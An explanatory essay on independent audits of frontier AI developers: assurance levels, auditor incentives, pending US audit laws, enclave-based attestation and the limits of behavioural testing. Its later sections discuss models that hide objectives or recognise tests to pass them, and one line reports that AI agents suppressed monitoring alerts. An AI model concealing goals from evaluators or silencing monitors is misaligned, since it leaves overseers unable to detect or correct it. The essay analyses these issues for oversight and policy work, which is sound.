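Dummy servers apparently fooled Super Micro's compliance team, and a developer could fool an auditor who reads only the documents the developer provides. Some audits are much more thorough, and a computer chip can be used to prove a few facts without relying on the developer's word. But even a good audit checks something narrower than whether a model is safe.

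### An audit, step by step

Suppose a developer's safety framework includes this promise: "Before our staff use a new model, we test whether it can disable its monitoring, and our safety committee approves the results." In early 2028, an outside audit firm checks whether the company kept the promise throughout 2027.

The audit firm and the company first settle the scope. The company would probably like to offer the model its customers use, which is likely to be its best behaved, but it also has research models, unreleased versions and versions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. Auditing only the flagship model is one way to make this error. An auditor can also approve a model that is harmless in a chat window but dangerous once it can use other software, or approve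 the defences of a public website while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected research server. Here the audit firm insists on covering all six models that staff used during the year.

Next, the firm needs criteria. A compliance review compares what the company did with the company's own framework. The promise doesn't specify how many tests are enough, so a company could keep it by running one weak test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also judge companies against regulations and good industry practice, and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

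The firm then asks for access to the models, test logs, committee minutes, records of who used each model and when, and the people who ran the tests. It also asks how the company used its computing power, and that information turns out to matter most.

The company has reported 200 test runs, and the firm repeats 30 of them, chosen at random. If the company misreported ten of the 200, the sample still has a 19 per cent chance of missing all ten. A sample also can't reveal a run that the company left off its list, but the computing records can. If the 200 runs account for 1,000 hours of chip time and the records show 1,100, the other 100 hours need an explanation.

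The tests are in order, but staff began to use the sixth model on 28 April, before the committee approved it on 3 May. The company gets a chance to correct factual errors, since the early users might have been the testers. They weren't, so the firm finds that the company kept its promise for five models and broke it for one. If the company had withheld the usage records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would want the firm to count the refusal against the company.

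The board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full report. The public gets a shorter version with the scope, conclusion, reasoning and level of confidence. "One breach in six models" would be far more informative than "broadly compliant".

A company can vary each part of this design. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in 2025, divides it into six questions: who reviews, which information they use, how they assess compliance, what the company discloses, how the findings guide development and release, and when the review takes place. For each question, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer. A developer could therefore let reviewers see almost everything but publish almost nothing. Its board would learn a lot, but the public would have to take the company's word for what the reviewers found. Timing also matters,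 because the reviewers in the invented audit found the breach months after staff began to use the model, too late to prevent any harm the model might already have done.

### Four levels of assurance

When an auditor approves a developer, readers need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table gives their January 2026 forecasts. The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

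| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the areas it sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Long-running concealment, secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
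| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws | Entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at AAL-1 sends questions to several versions of a model, with the safety filters on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The auditor might conclude that in three weeks it found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. That is better evidence than the company's word alone, but the auditor still takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit.

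At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It reruns some of the company's tests, compares policies with records of actual decisions, and interviews staff in several departments. It also checks statistically that customers get the same model it examined, which would have helped with the dummy servers. The auditor has a fair chance of catching a developer that ran ten tests and published the best eight, provided the auditor samples those tests.

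The top two levels are meant for companies that might cheat. At AAL-3, auditors can look at anything and follow major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, several independent teams carry out surprise inspections and may destroy sample chips to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word.

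They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Both levels are better at detecting mistakes than fraud. The audits practical today therefore suit an honest but careless developer, and would give much less protection against one that lied about a dangerous model.

Reviews don't always fit a single level. METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face hack relied on deeper access to OpenAI's records than a typical AAL-1 audit, but it did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked. Assigning that review a single level would mislead anyone who hadn't read its scope.

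### Auditors who worked for the polluters

An audit report is also a declaration, and the auditor may have a reason to falsify it. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, which they ran together with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made several changes at once:

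- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. When the engineers measured the smoke, 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied. This suggests that the firms were able to measure correctly and that their incentives led them to misreport.

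Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. False audits had allowed them to keep polluting until honest audits gave the regulator evidence it could act on.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits had the largest effect. The regulator also had an advantage that AI regulators lack, because an engineer can settle a question about smoke by measuring it, while no instrument measures a model's safety. An official could still repeat an auditor's test or read the same committee minutes, so back-checks would work for narrower claims.

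American AI policy so far mostly resembles the old Gujarat system. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, and Illinois's law requires developers to "retain" one, according to Skadden. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and the industry. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, they would forbid the audited company from paying the auditor.

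A state could go further at little cost by collecting a fee from each large developer, assigning the auditors itself and having officials repeat a fifth of the auditors' work. New York already plans to charge large developers for part of the cost of its new AI office. The obstacle is the number of auditors. Gujarat had plenty of audit firms to assign at random, but a state with three qualified AI auditors and six developers would have few to choose from.

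### Audit rules in law and on the way

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | A yearly independent audit of large developers |
| California, SB 813 | Law | A framework for independent verification organisations |
| California, AB 1405 | Law; registry due by 1 January 2029 | A register of AI auditors and standards for their independence |
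| California's November recommendations | Advice to the state | Safety standards set by the state, with compulsory outside checks |
| California, Assure Act | Bill | Auditors inside AI companies |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft from June | Verification organisations with a federal licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill from July | Independent audits of large frontier developers |

Of these laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. DLA Piper (2026) describes third-party audits of AI models, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an annual compliance audit. The difference matters because a compliance auditor checks whether the company met its obligations and may never test a model.

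The bill also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, retaining and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). Outsiders should therefore learn more than they would from a company's own announcement that it had passed. But an annual audit is slow compared with the pace of the industry. A developer could release a model in February 2028 and learn only from its November audit that it had skipped a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues would keep yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. They would add separate reviews after events such as releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change overnight.

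As de Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, California's two laws don't yet lead to the audit of any model. They set rules for auditors, but another law has to require the audits. The version of the bill analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) set minimum standards for audits carried out under any state statute, and SB 53 requires no audits. Some coverage nonetheless suggests that the two laws go as far as Illinois's, including the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

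According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new commission write two standards for auditors to apply. The minimum standard would have been based on existing state law, and the advanced one would have been for systems that go well beyond it. Two standards would give a good developer something to gain from an audit, because a single pass-or-fail standard wouldn't distinguish it from a developer that barely complied.

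The White House accord calls for auditors by the end of 2026 and Illinois calls for audits from 2028, but California's register of auditors doesn't have to be fully running until 2029. Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both California laws. Until the agencies finish, a developer will mostly have to judge for itself whether an auditor is qualified, despite its obvious conflict of interest.

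In November, a report to the governor recommended a much stricter system, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and outsiders would test and verify their models during training, development and use. Companies would also need verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. State standards would remove the main weakness of a compliance audit, which is that the audited company wrote the rules. However, the report is only advice, and it is less certain that officials can write good standards.

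Two California bills from December cover parts of this programme. The Assure Act would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). It would also let officials stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Auditors who work on site can notice a change on the day it happens, which is closer to AAL-3 than to a yearly visit. But they may also come to see the company's staff as colleagues, so the bill would work better if auditors rotated.

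The other bill is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent verification of monthly safety reports and limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to AI that improves itself. An auditor can check this limit against computing records, so it is easier to verify than most safety promises.

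The draft federal Great American AI Act would have the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license and oversee verification organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The audits would take place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An auditor that could lose its licence would have a reason to resist pressure from a developer that paid its fees. But the centre would have to inspect the auditors' work, and it is already short of staff. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In July its two sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

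### Proof from the hardware

An auditor and a developer may each have something to hide. The auditor doesn't want the developer to see its test questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model. Some processors have a sealed area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, which runs a program that even the owner of the machine can't read or change. A test could work like this:

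1. The auditor and the developer agree on a test program and record its digital fingerprint.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions.
3. The chip takes the fingerprints of the program and the model, runs the test and signs the fingerprints and the score with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. Anyone can check the signature with a public key from the chip's manufacturer.

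The signature, which engineers call an attestation, shows that this program gave this model this score. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype and ran common safety tests on Llama 3.1, which Meta offers for download. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that used enclaves on Nvidia chips. So far, these trials have covered only small systems that no customer uses.

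Like a chip's location signal, the signature proves only a narrow fact. It doesn't show that the tested model is the one customers get, unless the company also serves customers from an enclave and publishes those fingerprints. It also doesn't show how many times the developer ran the test before publishing the best score, though a public register of test plans or a counter inside the enclave would help with that. Nor does it show that the test itself is any good.

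The proof also depends on the security of the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from secure hardware made by Intel and AMD. Somebody with such a key could sign a score for a test that never ran. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most hackers lack but a developer that owns the data centre has. An enclave test is therefore safer on a computer that the auditor or a third party controls.

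Similar methods could help auditors find models they don't know about. If chips kept records of their work that nobody could alter, an auditor could add up the computing a company had used and look for a large amount that no declared project had used. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and consider it technically difficult. They expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing use largely on trust.

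### What tests of behaviour can't show

Neither access nor secure hardware solves the problem of a model that deliberately hides an ability or a goal, because the model will hide it inside the enclave too. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators increasingly want evidence of things that behavioural tests can't establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals a goal whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model without that goal.

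Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a set of tests exposes half of all such models and never accuses an innocent one. If the model passes, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

If models with hidden objectives can recognise every test and behave well in it, the tests expose none of them. The chance that a model has a hidden objective is then still 10 per cent after it passes, however many tests the developer runs.

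Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a set of rules seems to assume and the access that independent testers usually get. In a review of 21 laws and guidelines, they rate SB 53 among the worst, because verifying its claims about catastrophic risk would require closely examining the inside of a model, which outside testers rarely get to do. They rate Singapore's AI Verify scheme best of their main examples, because ordinary tests can settle many of its claims.

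Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for some purposes. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one success is enough, and they can measure bias or robustness well. For hidden goals and deception, Seth and Sankarapu want testers to examine the numbers inside the model as it works. Testers could use a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that learns which internal patterns go with, say, a dishonest answer. They could also use activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run into another and observing what changes. Seth and Sankarapu also suggest comparing a model before and after training. They would add these methods to the voluntary access that developers already give outside testers, and would limit in law how much weight behavioural evidence can carry.

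The evidence for technical checks is promising but limited. In one experiment, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. Suppose that 100 of a model's 100,000 answers are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them, but it would also flag 999 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. That is accurate enough to choose which answers a person should read, but not to conclude that a model is deceptive. In another experiment, teams with interpretability tools and access to the training data were better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team with neither, so the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

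The laws arguably demand less than Seth and Sankarapu suggest. SB 53 doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden goals, so a company could comply while admitting that it can't rule them out. They do separate what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify. Their criticism applies better to readers who treat a system card as proof of safety, and to companies that let them.

Another reply is that a model hiding its behaviour has to succeed every time. If it slips in 1 per cent of realistic runs, 500 runs have a 99.3 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its 54,000 internal coding tasks. This answers the argument only if the model can't tell tests from real use, and some models already can, according to research cited by Seth and Sankarapu.

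A developer could also assume that its model has a bad goal and show that the model still couldn't do much harm, because monitors would catch it and its permissions are limited. People can test those defences by attacking them. This is probably the most useful reply, because an auditor can at least investigate the defences, while nobody can verify that the model has no bad goal. But the defences have to work, and OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company suppressed monitoring alerts.

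Seth and Sankarapu admit that their preferred methods aren't ready to be relied on alone. For now, an auditor can truthfully report that it looked for hidden goals in specified ways and found none, but it can't certify that none exist. A law requiring it to do so would encourage false certificates.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so cost is a weak objection from the largest developers. For a company at Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost at least 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, plus staff time.

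In Illinois, where the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a developer that thought only about money might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to commission a thorough audit. Such a developer would more likely buy a cheap audit, which would cost less than the fine and avoid the bad publicity.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. An auditor with access to a model's weights gives thieves another person to target, and one who works for several developers could carry ideas between them. Privacy and export laws may also limit who can see some of the material. Companies face similar problems when they buy other companies, and they often let a small separate team read the sensitive files in a closed room. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, on computers the developer monitors, but the developer must not be able to watch the tests. These arrangements make leaks less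 likely but don't rule them out, so an auditor should get access to weights only when the audit requires it.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. If demand grows faster than the profession, developers will be able to find an inexperienced auditor who signs whatever they need. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in fields such as biology and security, and that a public body could accredit auditors and discipline bad ones, as the accounting regulator does. Neither would produce experienced auditors by 2028, but hiring specialists would let a few good lead auditors cover more companies.

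Critics of SB 53 are just as worried about the standards. ARI notes that a company could write in its framework that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and an auditor would then have to report full compliance. ARI wants both outside verification and a minimum standard, and it is right that verification is worth little without the standard.

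The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is developing shared industry practices that auditors could use as criteria. The Forum treats third-party assessments as a supplement to a developer's own tests. Its members know the technology better than any agency does, but they would be writing the criteria for their own audits.

Developers are less hostile to audits than they used to be. OpenAI supported Illinois's law although an industry trade group opposed it, according to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, and the six companies in the White House accord have all promised to hire auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) counts industry leaders among the growing number who want independent assessments. So far, developers have accepted only auditors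 they choose, who check them against standards the developers wrote. They would lose control of the standards under California's November recommendations and the choice of auditor under a Gujarat-style system.
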